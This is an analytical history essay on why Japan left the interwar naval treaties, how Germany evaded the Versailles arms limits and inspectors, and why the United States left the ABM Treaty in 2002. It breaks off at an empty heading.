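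The Japanese navy demanded a drastic revision of the treaties in 1934. In preliminary talks in London, Japan proposed a "common upper limit" that would set the same maximum for the American, British and Japanese navies. It also wanted to abolish or sharply reduce what it called aggressive warships. US Secretary of State Cordell Hull rejected the common limit, arguing that countries should have equal security, which did not require equal fleets because their defensive needs differed. The United States had to defend coasts on two oceans, so equal totals would have left Japan stronger in the western Pacific.

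On 19 December 1934, the Privy Council, a body of senior advisers to the emperor, passed a resolution on ending the treaty, according to the Japan Center for Asian Historical Records' *Resolution of Privy Council* (1934). The Waikato Times' *Washington Treaty* (1934), a New Zealand press report, describes naval leaders joyfully sending the news by wireless to squadrons and bases. Japan gave formal notice on 29 December.

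Under Article XXIII, the Washington Naval Treaty would end on 31 December 1936 if any party gave notice at least two years before that date. Otherwise, it would continue until two years after a party gave notice. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, so the treaty ended on the earliest date its terms allowed.

Saito told the Americans that Japan had "no intention whatever to proceed to naval aggrandisement", but in the same year Japanese designers began work on battleships twice the size the treaties allowed.

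The full conference opened in London in December 1935. Admiral Nagano Osami again proposed the common upper limit, the other delegations again refused it, and Japan withdrew on 15 January 1936. A Japanese spokesman, quoted in the Ashburton Guardian's *Naval Policy* (1936), called the Washington ratio unfair but said Japan did not mean to build up to the American and British level. If he meant it, Japan was asking for a right it did not plan to use. The demand may have been about rank, which a slightly larger tonnage allowance would be unlikely to settle. It also had a practical use, because a low enough common limit would have forced the Americans to cut their fleet.

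The United States and Britain did little to keep Japan in the treaties. Roosevelt sent a diplomat and the head of the navy to the conference instead of cabinet members, and the British prime minister stayed away. Both governments expected to win any naval race, and the end of the Washington treaty would free the Americans to fortify their Pacific islands. The Los Angeles Times wrote, "So now for a naval race!" Every naval power at the conference except Britain and the United States refused to continue the ratios, according to a statement to the US Senate reproduced by ibiblio. The Washington treaty and the main limits of the 1930 treaty lapsed at the end of 1936.

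### The treaty that replaced them

Britain, the United States and France signed a weaker agreement in March 1936, the *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (text at NavWeaps). It dropped the ratios and limited only individual ships. Battleships could not exceed 35,000 tons, and carriers could not exceed 23,000. Battleship guns could not exceed 14 inches, but this limit would rise to 16 if any Washington signatory had not accepted it by April 1937. Japan did not accept it. Each party also had to announce its building programme every year and share the details of each ship at least four months before laying the keel.

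The escalator clause, Article 25, applied if a country outside the treaty ordered, built or acquired a ship over the limits. A party could then depart from the limits, but only as far as its own security required. It first had to tell the other parties what it planned and why, consult them on keeping the departure small, and wait three months. Another article let a party change its yearly programme if other circumstances affected its security, but it could not give another party's building within the limits as a reason.

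After Japan refused to say whether it was building larger battleships, the parties used the escalator clause in 1938 to raise the limit to 45,000 tons. The clause let them respond without abandoning their agreement with one another, but it did not restrain Japan. Britain had also made separate naval agreements in Europe, including one with Germany in 1935. When war began in September 1939, the British government denounced what remained of the naval treaties. The Admiralty had concluded the month before that too little could be saved to make partial suspension worthwhile.

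### Did cheating matter?

Japan and the United States both built ships over the limits. Hoffman reports that Japan understated the displacement of new cruisers by as much as 3,000 tons, against a limit of 10,000. The American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* were also 3,000 tons over theirs, and the United States modernised its old battleships so heavily that Britain protested. Without inspectors, foreign observers could count warships but could not easily determine their displacement.

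The extra tonnage allowed more armour, guns or fuel, but it did not give Japan more ships. Hoffman finds no sign that the extra tonnage decided a battle, and credits Japan's early night victories around Guadalcanal to better tactics, training and weapons. Japan laid the keel of the giant battleship *Yamato*, the best-known supposed violation, in 1937, after the limits had expired, so the ship did not break them.

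Cheating also does little to explain why Japan left. Neither Japan, in its message to Washington, nor Hull, in his reply, accused the other side of cheating. They disagreed about what the ratio should be.

### Rise, fear or domestic politics

By 1934, Japan had gained on the United States in ships but had not closed the gap in industrial capacity. Its naval leaders, however, had changed their view of American intentions. Maurer and Maurer argue that these leaders stopped believing Katō Tomosaburō's warning about American wealth, reasoning that the wealth would matter little if American politicians lacked the will to spend it on a navy. This was plausible because the United States had left its treaty quotas unfilled for a decade.

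Japan's lead in modern ships and its fear of new American building could both explain why it left, if the navy was looking at different periods. The navy could extend its lead for some years, but under the treaty that lead was certain to shrink as the Americans filled their quotas. A state in that position has reason to leave while it is ahead, and the 1930 cruiser timetable and the Vinson-Trammell Act both pointed to the mid-1930s as the time to do it.

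The act of 1934 did not create Japan's wish to leave the treaties. The navy had set its 70 per cent goal in 1907, and the Fleet Faction had opposed the treaties since 1922. The Japanese spokesman did say that American building to treaty limits "causes uneasiness in Japan", but he said it a year after Japan gave notice, so it is weak evidence of why Japan did so. American building probably made the case for leaving more urgent and easier to win.

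The navy still had to persuade the government to leave the treaties. In *Institutional Dynamics, Civil-Military Relations and Japan's 1936 Withdrawal from the Washington System*, Fatton (2017) considers the navy's position rational, because its duty was to oppose limits that endangered the country's security, and the treaty limits did so by the mid-1930s. He argues that civilian leaders should have weighed the navy's advice against diplomatic concerns, and he blames their failure to do so on defects in civil-military relations that dated from the early Meiji era. Meiji University's *Workshop with Dr. Lionel Fatton* (2017) summarises his view that the government overreacted to a limited American threat. In a later book, Fatton adds that the navy persuaded policymakers that the United States was inherently hostile.

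Fatton's distinction is useful because Japanese officials disagreed about how to respond to the same balance of power. Diplomats and even some generals thought it foolish to provoke an arms race. But the institutional defects alone cannot explain the exit, because the same constitution was in force in 1922 and 1930, when civilian governments accepted ratios that much of the navy opposed. After 1930, the senior naval posts changed hands, and opposing the men who held them became more dangerous. The shooting of Hamaguchi, who had been the treaty's clearest defender, was a warning to his successors.

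The economic case for limits had also weakened. In 1930, governments thought cutting spending would restore prosperity. By the mid-1930s, Dingman observes, deficit spending had quickly revived Japan's economy, even when the money went on warships. The savings that had attracted finance ministers to the treaty no longer looked like much of a benefit.

The expected shift in power therefore gave the Fleet Faction an argument, but it does not explain why the faction won in 1934 after losing in 1930. The change in Japanese politics explains that better. It is harder to say whether a more moderate government would have kept the treaty going for long, because it would have had to accept a navy growing weaker relative to America's while Japan's conquests in China made war with the United States more likely.

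### Did leaving improve Japan's position?

Leaving the treaties seemed to help Japan at first. Roosevelt hoped that American restraint would bring Japan back to the negotiating table, and the United States was slow to build beyond the old limits. But by 1939 the United States had more ships under construction than Japan. In July 1940, after Germany had defeated France, a single act of Congress authorised another 1,325,000 tons of warships, about two and a half times the American battleship limit of 1922.

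| | Japan | United States | Japan's share of the US figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battleship limit under the 1922 treaty | 315,000 tons | 525,000 tons | 60% |
| Modern cruisers, built or building in 1927 | 214,000 tons | 155,000 tons | 138% |
| Aircraft carriers in 1936 | 79,000 tons | Under 85,000 tons | Over 93% |
| New battleships completed after 1936 | 2 | 10 | 20% |

Japan's two new battleships, *Yamato* and *Musashi*, displaced up to 72,000 tons each, more than any of the ten American ones. Their size did not make up for Japan's smaller number of ships, and by then aircraft carriers mattered more than the size or number of battleships.

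Japanese leaders saw the danger before most of the American ships were finished. A government paper of September 1941, which Costlow quotes, warned that American naval preparedness "will surpass the naval power of our Empire after next autumn" and that Japan would then have to surrender without a fight. It recommended attacking soon. Under the treaty, American battleship tonnage could not have exceeded Japan's by more than two-thirds. Leaving gave Japan a few years of advantage but led to an arms race that Katō Tomosaburō had predicted it would lose.

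Japan's exit was only one cause of that race. Hoffman argues that Japanese, German and Italian aggression stimulated American rearmament more than the end of the limits did. If Japan had stayed in the treaty and still gone to war in China, the United States might eventually have left instead. But by leaving, Japan removed the one legal barrier to American naval expansion that it could have kept in place.

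### What the treaties achieved while they lasted

The treaties lasted for the term originally agreed, and for most of that time they limited the signatories' navies as intended. The naval powers scrapped or cancelled 66 battleships under the Washington treaty, and Japan completed no new battleships during the fifteen-year building halt. After the London treaty, Japanese naval building programmes fell to their lowest level since the First World War.

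Costlow objects that the treaties weakened the navies that later had to fight Japan. He argues that Congress expected further limits and so declined to pay for ships it might soon have to scrap, and that this restraint encouraged Japan to think it could catch up. Hoffman answers that Congress was already cutting the navy before the Washington conference, and afterwards left even the permitted ships unbuilt. He thinks that thrift and pacifism kept the Western navies small, and that without the treaties they would have faced a larger Japanese fleet.

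Hoffman's argument is stronger, partly because Costlow's own first lesson supports it. That lesson is that arms control usually ratifies decisions governments have already made. If so, the treaties were hardly the main cause of American weakness. The freeze on Pacific bases deserves more blame, because it constrained the United States in a way that budgets alone might not have. The naval historian Samuel Eliot Morison blamed the treaties for leaving Guam and the Philippines defenceless. But the freeze had also persuaded Japan to accept the 60 per cent ratio, and Congress spent almost nothing on fortifying Hawaii, where the treaty allowed it.

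## How did Germany get round the Versailles arms limits, and why was it not stopped?

Unlike Japan, Germany had no exit clause. Its armed forces secretly evaded the Versailles arms limits from the early 1920s, and Hitler publicly repudiated the limits in 1935. Allied inspectors and diplomats discovered much of the secret rearmament while it was still small, but their governments could not agree on a response.

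### An imposed treaty

Part V of the treaty limited the army to 100,000 soldiers, of whom no more than 4,000 could be officers. It abolished conscription and dissolved the General Staff, the body of officers that planned Germany's wars. Soldiers had to enlist for twelve years, so the army could not build up a reserve by training men briefly and sending them home. Germany could not have tanks, poison gas or military aircraft. The naval clauses, printed in the U.S. State Department's *Section II.—Naval clauses*, allowed 15,000 men and 36 warships in commission, the largest of which were six ageing battleships. Replacement battleships could not exceed 10,000 tons, and Germany could not build or buy submarines, even commercial ones.

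According to the notes in the U.S. State Department's *Chapter I.—Effectives and cadres of the German Army*, the German delegates had offered to accept the main ideas of Part V if Germany joined the League of Nations at once and other states took the same steps within two years. The Allies insisted that Germany disarm first and unconditionally. They promised only to open negotiations on a general reduction of armaments, which never produced a general treaty. Burns and Urquidi (1968), in *Disarmament in Perspective*, a study for the US arms control agency, doubt that this failure had any legal effect. But it gave Germany a strong moral argument, which prepared many people in Britain and America to accept the end of the limits.

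Germany's rivals had accepted no limits under Part V, so Germany could not lose their restraint by cheating. It would have been better off without the treaty from the first day, and its compliance depended mainly on what it thought the Allies would do if it refused.

### The inspectors

The Allies set up three Commissions of Control, for the army, the navy and aviation. Under the articles in the U.S. State Department's *Section IV.—Inter-Allied Commissions of Control*, inspectors could go anywhere in Germany as often as they liked, and the German government had to supply documents and labour. Germany also paid for the commissions, which cost almost 29 million gold marks. The largest, the Military Commission, had 337 officers and about 700 other ranks to cover the whole country.

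The control commissions had no power to enforce compliance. If a German commander turned inspectors away, the commissions had to ask higher Allied bodies to apply pressure. Their mandate covered only the clauses with a deadline, about half of the conditions in Part V. They also started late, because the treaty came into force nearly seven months after it was signed. In that time, hundreds of thousands of weapons passed into civilian hands. Germany also claimed to have destroyed other stocks before anyone could check.

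Much of what the inspectors had to judge also had civilian uses. Nitrogen compounds could go into fertiliser or gunpowder. General Francis Bingham, who led the armaments inspectors, ruled on which rifles counted as military, but admitted that practically the same machinery made both sporting and military rifles.

German obstruction was mostly bureaucratic. Liaison officers assigned to the inspectors delayed visits, said they needed higher authority, or failed to turn up, which gave barracks commanders an excuse to refuse entry. Brian Gordon's *Long-Term Deception* (2018), a CIA journal article on German air rearmament, reports that German officials were shocked when the Allies permitted a liaison office at all, because they had expected inspectors to travel wherever they wished without warning. Crowds stoned Allied vehicles in two Bavarian towns in 1922, though Bingham considered such incidents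 abnormal.

Even so, the inspectors oversaw a great deal of disarmament. In August 1921 a committee under the French marshal Ferdinand Foch, who deeply distrusted German intentions, reported that Germany had cut its army to 100,000 men, destroyed the designated arms, reduced its stocks to treaty levels and abolished conscription. But inspectors had found 57 unauthorised aircraft in four factories, and Germany had not finished disbanding its paramilitary groups or converting its arms factories.

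Inspections almost stopped in January 1923, when France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr, Germany's industrial centre, over unpaid reparations. Germany then refused to deal with French or Belgian inspectors. Inspectors began a general inspection only in September 1924, making almost 800 visits in six weeks. They concluded that Germany had revived the General Staff under another name, was training short-term recruits and still held surplus weapons.

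The Allies responded by staying in the northern Rhineland, which they had been due to leave in January 1925. This gave Germany a reason to cooperate, and in October the arms maker Krupp began to demolish its large gunmaking plants. But relations were improving with the Locarno agreements of that year, and Britain was impatient to end the inspections. The Allies left the northern zone by the end of January 1926 with several violations unresolved. They dissolved the Military Commission a year later, before settling a dispute over German fortifications.

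### Methods of evasion

The most ambitious evasion took place in the Soviet Union, where the inspectors had no right to go. General Hans von Seeckt, who commanded the German army from 1920 to 1926, saw the Soviet government as a natural partner because it was equally hostile to the post-war settlement and to Poland. The historian Ian Johnson traces the cooperation through Russian and German archives in *Sowing the Wind*, published by War on the Rocks. Seeckt first encouraged German firms to move banned production to Soviet factories, but most of the ventures failed. Junkers, which ran an aircraft plant near Moscow, lost so much money that its owner leaked the programme to members of the German parliament. The *Manchester Guardian* published the story on 3 December 1926, and the German government fell. Eight days after the story appeared, the Allies announced that they would withdraw the inspectors.

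The scandal did not end the cooperation. The two armies came to rely on joint bases, all of which closed in 1933.

- **Lipetsk, for aircraft.** The Soviet air force handed this airfield to the Germans in 1925. Nearly 1,000 German pilots, observers, mechanics and engineers lived there over the years, and all seven German aircraft makers sent prototypes for testing.
- **Kazan, for tanks.** At this school, known as Kama, officers of both armies trained together while Krupp, Daimler and M.A.N. tested designs that led to the Panzer I to IV.
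- **Podosinki and Tomka, for poison gas.** Scientists from both countries tested chemical agents and ways to disperse them from 1926.

To hide the link with Lipetsk, the army formally discharged officers while they trained there, and aircraft flew in disguised as mail planes.

In 1922 the German navy subsidised a submarine design office in The Hague, the Ingenieurskantoor voor Scheepsbouw, so that German engineers could keep up with submarine construction. This may not have broken the treaty, whose submarine clause prohibited construction or acquisition "in Germany". Burns and Urquidi think private firms could legally make forbidden weapons abroad even if the German military paid them. By 1930 British intelligence also knew of German arms work in Sweden, Switzerland and Finland.

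At home, the army trained more men than it was allowed to keep. It discharged some soldiers long before their twelve-year terms ended and gave others short courses. The British attaché estimated that about 7,000 men received this illegal training in 1929. A force of supposed labourers known as the Black Reichswehr had between 20,000 and 80,000 members until 1923, when one of its commanders attempted a coup and the authorities disbanded it. Border guards in the east eventually numbered about 45,000. An office called the Truppenamt continued the planning work of the old General Staff.

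Germany paid for its secret arms programmes from the ordinary state budget. Each year, the government asked parliament for more than it needed under headings such as parts and labour, then diverted the excess to these programmes. After the inspectors left, a separate "blue" budget provided 10 million reichsmarks for airfields and other facilities in places that foreign attachés seldom visited.

Historians disagree about how much civilian ministers knew. Seeckt wrote in 1922 that the army must keep even official knowledge of the Soviet negotiations from the government, and Johnson describes ministers as largely ignorant when the Junkers story broke. Burns and Urquidi cite Hans Gatzke, who studied the foreign minister Gustav Stresemann and found that the leading members of each cabinet in the 1920s knew of the violations at least in general terms, and some actively helped. The budgets support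 Gatzke's finding, since the chancellor's office took part in submitting the inflated requests.

Germany used civilian aviation as cover for training military pilots and designing military aircraft. A commercial flying school opened in 1922 and supplied pilots to the state airline Lufthansa, some of whom went on to military training at Lipetsk. The Allies had relaxed some limits on civil aircraft after Germany argued that it needed the planes for mail, advertising and sport. In 1926 they let Germany build high-performance aircraft for air shows and speed records, and these designs became the basis for some of the military prototypes.

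In 1928 Germany laid down the first of its "pocket battleships", officially within the 10,000-ton limit. Its designers saved weight by welding the hull, which let them add armour and guns that gave the ship nearly the striking power of a battleship.

Before 1933, the army built few of the weapons it was testing. It kept the designs ready for mass production later. This was cheaper than buying weapons that would soon be obsolete, and it left less for an inspector to find.

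### Did the inspections fail?

The commission declared in its final report of January 1927, which Johnson quotes, that "Germany has never disarmed, has never had the intention of disarming". Burns and Urquidi argue, by contrast, that no significant evasion went undetected and that the secret work before 1933 added little to Germany's strength.

Germany was still militarily weak in the early 1930s. In 1931 the army had ten tanks and 70 military aircraft, and in March 1933 its command reported only enough ammunition for fourteen days of war with Poland. The army planned to mobilise 21 divisions, or about 300,000 men, but its ordnance office thought this unrealistic and the army prepared for sixteen. France kept more than 350,000 men in Europe even before mobilising.

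Burns and Urquidi's claim about detection is weaker. The Allies did not know about the first agreements with the Soviet Union, and the public learned of the programme from a disgruntled manufacturer, not an inspector. Gordon adds that the commission missed the aviation staff hidden in the Defence Ministry. Burns and Urquidi admit that the German documents may make the inspectors look more successful than they were, because violators may avoid leaving written evidence.

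It is also unclear how much cheating the inspectors prevented. Berenice Carroll, whose work Burns and Urquidi summarise, examined German mobilisation plans and ordnance reports and found no significant rise in the general level of rearmament after the inspectors left in 1927. She points to other restraints. The limits had become part of German law, many Germans approved of disarmament, and governments did not want to endanger their foreign policy. Foreign intelligence might still discover a violation, and industrialists feared the consequences. Yet the Lipetsk base expanded greatly from 1927, and airfield construction increased. Germany seems to have kept acquiring few weapons while preparing more actively to build them.

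Johnson argues that Hitler could not have launched his wars without the technical results of Germany's cooperation with the Soviets. That is difficult to establish, because Germany had six years after the bases closed to develop weapons openly or at home before war broke out, though the bases did save it time. The Versailles limits kept down the number of German weapons, which inspectors could count, but did much less to stop Germans from learning how to design and use them.

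### From secret to open rearmament

Hitler became chancellor in January 1933 but did not speed up rearmament immediately. In October he withdrew Germany from the League's disarmament conference in Geneva and announced that it would leave the League too. Late that year he decided to triple the army to 300,000 men, but shortages of equipment delayed him for about eighteen months. Burns and Urquidi reproduce two differing estimates of the army's size, by the historians Burkhart Mueller-Hillebrand and Georges Castellan.

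| Date | Mueller-Hillebrand | Castellan |
|---|---|---|
| 1931–1932 | 100,000 | 96,000 |
| April 1933 | 102,000 | 130,000 |
| Autumn 1933 | 110,000 | 160,000 |
| April 1934 | 170,000 | 215,000 |
| Autumn 1934 | 240,000 | 290,000 |

Hitler had reason to hide this growth until early 1935, because an open violation might have led France to occupy the Saar, a coal region under League administration that was due to vote on its future that January. The Saar voted to rejoin Germany and did so on 1 March. On 9 March Hitler announced that Germany had an air force, and a week later he announced conscription and an army of 36 divisions, or about 550,000 men. The League Council condemned him in April, but Germany rejected the resolution and suffered no penalty.

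Britain then signed the Anglo-German Naval Agreement of 18 June 1935, which permitted Germany a fleet of 35 per cent of the British Commonwealth's tonnage and submarines normally up to 45 per cent of the British total. The agreement cancelled the naval clauses of Versailles between the two countries, although the clauses still applied legally to the other parties. Britain wanted to bring Germany into the wider system of naval limits, and Germany had been building beyond the Versailles limits for years. But Britain had approved one violation of Part V only two months after voting to condemn others.

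In March 1936 German troops entered the Rhineland, the border region that Germany had to keep free of soldiers. This violated both Versailles and the Locarno pact, which Germany had signed voluntarily. In April 1939 Hitler renounced the naval agreement with Britain, which had lasted less than four years. A defeated country has an obvious motive to cheat on a treaty imposed on it, but under Hitler, Germany also abandoned agreements it had chosen to make.

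Hitler repudiated the limits in March 1935, before Germany had caught up militarily, which does not fit easily with a simple account based on the balance of power. Burns and Urquidi conclude that Germany's standing army was then still smaller than Britain's or France's, and that its navy and air force were weaker still. Germany did have a large industrial capacity that it could use to make weapons, including Europe's biggest chemical industry, but it had had much of it throughout the 1920s, so the bigger change was in what each side was willing to do.

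### After detection, what?

The American strategist Fred Iklé argued in his 1961 article *After Detection – What?* that detection deters a violator only if it expects to lose more from the response than it gains from the violation. Ending the treaty would not have punished Germany, so the Allies needed a penalty from outside it.

In May 1921 the Allies jointly threatened to occupy the Ruhr unless Germany met their demands on disarmament and reparations. Germany gave way, and by the autumn it had carried out most of the outstanding arms clauses. When France and Belgium did occupy the Ruhr in 1923, Britain refused to take part, and the main effect on disarmament was that inspections stopped.

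The Allies disagreed about why Germany was slow to comply, as well as about penalties. British leaders usually thought Germany was unable to carry out the terms faster, while French leaders thought it was unwilling. After 1927 Britain also argued that only the League had the authority to act on violations. The League had a right to investigate, but no member ever asked it to inspect Germany.

British officers continued to collect evidence of violations. In January 1930 General George Milne, the head of the British army, described eight kinds, including secret weapons experiments and illegal reserves, but he did not believe that the German army threatened the peace of Europe. Two years later Colonel James Marshall-Cornwall, the military attaché in Berlin, described anti-tank guns with wooden barrels on steel carriages. Soldiers could train with these dummies, and a unit with real barrels in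 storage could fit them in a few hours. Marshall-Cornwall considered most of the violations defensive and blamed them on "petty restrictions", though he warned that Germany was preparing for later expansion.

These assessments were reasonable, but they made a response harder to justify. It was safest for the Allies to punish Germany while its army was weak, but at that stage each violation looked too small to be worth a crisis. By the time the violations were clearly dangerous, responding had become riskier.

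In October 1933 the French general staff estimated that the German army had about 140,000 men, a figure between the two historians' estimates for that autumn. In August France had already sent Britain a dossier on German violations and asked for comments, as a first step towards taking the case to the League. The War Office agreed with about 90 per cent of the evidence, but the Foreign Office avoided replying for months. In January 1934 the Foreign Office warned that an appeal to the League would bring "a direct conflict between our two countries", and France apparently dropped the plan.

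Britain had several reasons for not accusing Germany publicly. It hoped that the Geneva conference would produce a new treaty that made some German rearmament legal, and it feared that accusations would wreck the talks. Many British officials also thought the Versailles limits unfair. The foreign secretary, John Simon, added that much of the British evidence came from secret sources and could not serve as public proof. Inspectors could have provided such proof, so their withdrawal in 1927 reduced the Allies' ability to use what they knew more than it reduced their knowledge.

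Faulty estimates made the Allies still more cautious. France often counted members of Nazi paramilitary groups as trained soldiers, and in February 1934 Marshal Philippe Pétain told his government that Germany already had 840,000 of them. Johnson writes that France lacked the power to stop German rearmament alone. Burns and Urquidi think that when German troops entered the Rhineland in 1936, France was far stronger and had enough soldiers, but it lacked British support and did not realise how large its advantage was.

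From 1935 the German government encouraged such overestimates. Gordon, drawing on the deception scholar Barton Whaley, describes how it stopped hiding its air force and began to exaggerate it. It repainted transport aircraft to look like new bombers and flew them in mass displays beside fighters that did not yet have suitable weapons. It still hid its spending, publishing a military budget of about 340 million reichsmarks in 1936 when the true figure was over three billion. German officials also gave a tour of their aircraft factories to the American aviator Charles Lindbergh, who told Allied officials that military action against Germany would be foolhardy. The British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, took that assessment to the Munich conference in 1938.

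## Why did the United States leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002?

The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in June 2002 under the treaty's exit clause. The Soviet Union, the other original party, no longer existed, and Russia was much weaker. But the American government said it was leaving because of threats from terrorists and smaller states, which had never been parties to the treaty.

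### A bargain to stay vulnerable

An anti-ballistic missile system tracks incoming warheads and fires interceptors to destroy them. Even a system too weak to stop a full attack can upset deterrence, because if its owner struck first, it would have to stop only the few enemy missiles that survived. The rival would respond by building more missiles, so the preamble to the treaty (1972) states that limits on defences "would be a substantial factor in curbing the race in strategic offensive arms".

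The treaty barred each country from defending its whole territory. Each could protect two areas, its capital and one field of long-range missiles, with up to 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one area each. The Soviet Union kept its site around Moscow, and the United States kept one in North Dakota, which it shut down in 1976.

Other rules guarded against breakout. The parties could not develop, test or deploy defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. Large radars take years to build, so the treaty also restricted where they could go. New early-warning radars had to be on the edge of a country's territory and face outward, where they would be less useful for guiding interceptors. Each side used its own satellites and other intelligence to check the other's compliance, and promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring.

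The treaty suited Washington partly because Congress did not want to pay for a large missile defence system. *The Purposes of Arms Control* recounts that President Richard Nixon proposed a twelve-site system called Safeguard in 1969, and that funding for its first phase passed the Senate only on the vice president's tie-breaking vote. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy believed that American electronics and computing would eventually produce a far better system than the Soviet one. Since Congress would not fund it yet, they wanted to limit the Soviets to the same low level of defences as the United States. Officials at the State Department and the arms control agency wanted low limits because they thought missile defences dangerous in anyone's hands.

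The Soviet Union accepted low limits on missile defenses in principle as soon as the United States proposed them in 1970. There is little evidence of Soviet motives, but the treaty did restrict a technology in which Defense Secretary Melvin Laird expected the United States to beat the Soviet Union.

The treaty had no end date, but officials at the Pentagon and on the National Security Council staff insisted on an exit clause, which the Soviet negotiators thought unnecessary. The American officials saw the treaty as a way to delay the competition until American technology and politics were ready for it.

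### Strains on the treaty

In 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme that included lasers and other weapons in space. The treaty banned testing space-based defences, so from 1985 his administration argued for a looser reading. Article II defines an ABM system as one that counters long-range missiles, "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. The administration said this definition covered only the technologies of 1972, which would allow the United States to test lasers in space. Under the traditional reading, the word "currently" showed that the listed components were only examples, and the definition covered any device that did the same job.

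The traditional reading fits the treaty's purpose better, since the looser one would have let either side prepare a nationwide defence using new technology. *The Purposes of Arms Control* describes the negotiating record as ambiguous. The dispute had little practical effect, because the new weapons were still not ready to test or deploy when Reagan left office.

Meanwhile, the Soviet Union was violating the treaty. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, facing across Soviet territory. Soviet officials said it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted, but in 1989 they admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. The United States stayed in the treaty throughout. Eric Edelman, later a senior Pentagon official under George W. Bush, writes in *Arms Control* (2021), a paper for the think tank CSBA, that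 Moscow had to admit and correct its violations before the arms agreements at the end of the Cold War were possible.

The Soviet collapse in 1991 removed much of the hostility behind the treaty. Russia kept the Soviet long-range missiles on its soil, and the American government continued to treat the ABM Treaty as binding. The pressure to change it came from other countries' missiles. In 1998 a national commission warned that long-range missiles were spreading, and that August North Korea tested its Taepodong-1 missile. Edelman writes that the test, along with worries about Iraq and Iran, led President Bill Clinton's administration to seek to amend the treaty. The administration wanted a limited defence that could stop a small attack or an accidental launch.

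Russia refused any amendment to the ABM Treaty. It called the treaty the "cornerstone of strategic stability" and said that the agreements on offensive weapons depended on it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Missile Defense* (2002). In 2000, Russia made its acceptance of START II, a 1993 treaty to cut long-range weapons, conditional on the survival of the ABM Treaty.

Congress had changed its mind since 1969. In 1999 the Senate voted 97 to 3 for the National Missile Defense Act, which made it American policy to deploy a defence against limited missile attacks as soon as the technology allowed. It was still unclear whether the system would work or what it would cost. Boese (2000), in *Official Projections of NMD Costs Rise by Billions*, reported government estimates of nearly three to five times the Pentagon's usual figure of $12.7 billion. After two failed tests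 in 2000, Clinton left his successor to decide whether to deploy the system.

### The case for leaving, and the objections

According to the Arms Control Association, Bush reportedly telephoned President Vladimir Putin on 7 December 2001 to warn him of the withdrawal. Bush gave formal notice on 13 December. He said that the treaty was outdated because the Soviet Union was gone and Russia was no longer an enemy. In his view, the greatest threats now came from terrorists and "rogue states", and the treaty stopped the United States from developing defences against their missiles.

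The treaty's supreme interests clause required a withdrawing party to give six months' notice and state its reasons. The American note, reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, said that states and other groups had acquired or were seeking weapons of mass destruction, and that several states were developing long-range missiles. It added that some of these groups had recently shown they were willing to attack, evidently a reference to 11 September.

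The September 11 attacks were weak evidence for missile defence, because the hijackers used airliners. The missile threat was a better argument, though it was still a forecast. North Korea did not test an intercontinental missile until 2017, so the Bush administration was right that the threat was growing but had more time than its urgency implied.

Leading Democrats disputed the urgency too. In reactions collected in the Acronym Institute's *US Withdrawal from ABM Treaty, December 13* (2001), Senator Joseph Biden argued that a long-range missile was the least likely threat, because whoever fired it would be identified and would invite annihilation. Senator Thomas Daschle said that the planned tests did not need to happen so early. Senator Carl Levin expected each side to build new weapons in response to the other's.

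Putin called the decision "mistaken" and said that Russia had refused repeated American proposals to leave the treaty jointly, much as the other naval powers had refused such a proposal from Japan in 1934. He also said that Russia would have amended the treaty to permit American tests, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S. Decision to Withdraw From the ABM Treaty*. This would have met part of the American complaint, but the United States said in the note that it also had to deploy defences for its whole territory, its forces abroad and its allies. Article I of the treaty banned nationwide defence, and Article IX banned the transfer of ABM systems to other states. A change to the testing rules would have left both bans in place.

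### Did Russia's weakness make it cheap to leave?

In 2001 Russia's economy was about 3 per cent the size of America's at market exchange rates, and Russia could not have afforded a large build-up in response. Secretary of State Colin Powell gave a different reason for expecting no arms race, saying that the Russians did not feel threatened. As proof, he cited Putin's proposed limit of 1,500 to 2,200 warheads, slightly lower than Bush's range of 1,700 to 2,200. The offer does not prove this, because a government that cannot afford its arsenal also has reason to want its rival to make cuts.

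Russia's remaining strength also helped. It still had thousands of nuclear warheads, and a limited American system could have stopped at most a small fraction of them. Putin told Russians that the withdrawal was no threat because their country had long had a way to overcome missile defences. Russia therefore had no immediate need for an arms race, which it was too poor to start anyway.

Putin also wanted good relations with Washington, which Russia was helping in the war in Afghanistan. But Vladimir Lukin, a former ambassador to the United States, complained that the Americans had used Russia's help and then announced their exit from the treaty. General Anatoly Kvashnin, chief of the general staff, thought Russia could solve the military problem but warned of "a new round of the arms race".

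China had more reason to worry. It had only about twenty missiles that could reach the continental United States, few enough that a modest defence might stop them, especially after an American first strike. But it was not a party to the treaty and had no say in its future. Biden warned that China might build a larger arsenal than it otherwise would have. The Swedish foreign minister, Anna Lindh, said on the day of the announcement that China was already citing American missile defence to justify expanding its forces.

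Russia's weakness thus explains why the United States could leave the treaty at little risk better than it explains why it wanted to leave. Since 1972, some American officials had expected the country to outgrow the treaty, and the threat from smaller states gave them a new argument for leaving. If the Soviet Union had survived with its forces and budget intact, a president who left for that reason would have risked an immediate Soviet build-up.

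### The first months

The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002 with little protest, as Boese (2002) reported in *U.S. Withdraws From ABM Treaty; Global Response Muted*. A few days later, the United States broke ground on a missile defence site in Alaska that the treaty would have prohibited, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*.

On 14 June Russia declared that START II no longer bound it. Boese (2002), in *Russia Declares Itself No Longer Bound by START II*, called this "more symbolic than substantive", because the treaty had never taken effect and probably never would have. But START II would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads, one of the cheapest ways to overwhelm a defence, and its end left Russia free to keep and build them.

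Bush and Putin had already signed a replacement, the Moscow Treaty, on 24 May. It committed each side to reduce its deployed long-range warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200, and set no limits on missile defence. Bush had at first insisted on making his cuts without any treaty (Congressional Research Service, 2003), but Putin got the legally binding agreement he had asked for. In a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2002), one of the experts who had warned against withdrawal conceded that there was "concern but no outrage" and that relations with Russia had never been better.

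### What the United States built

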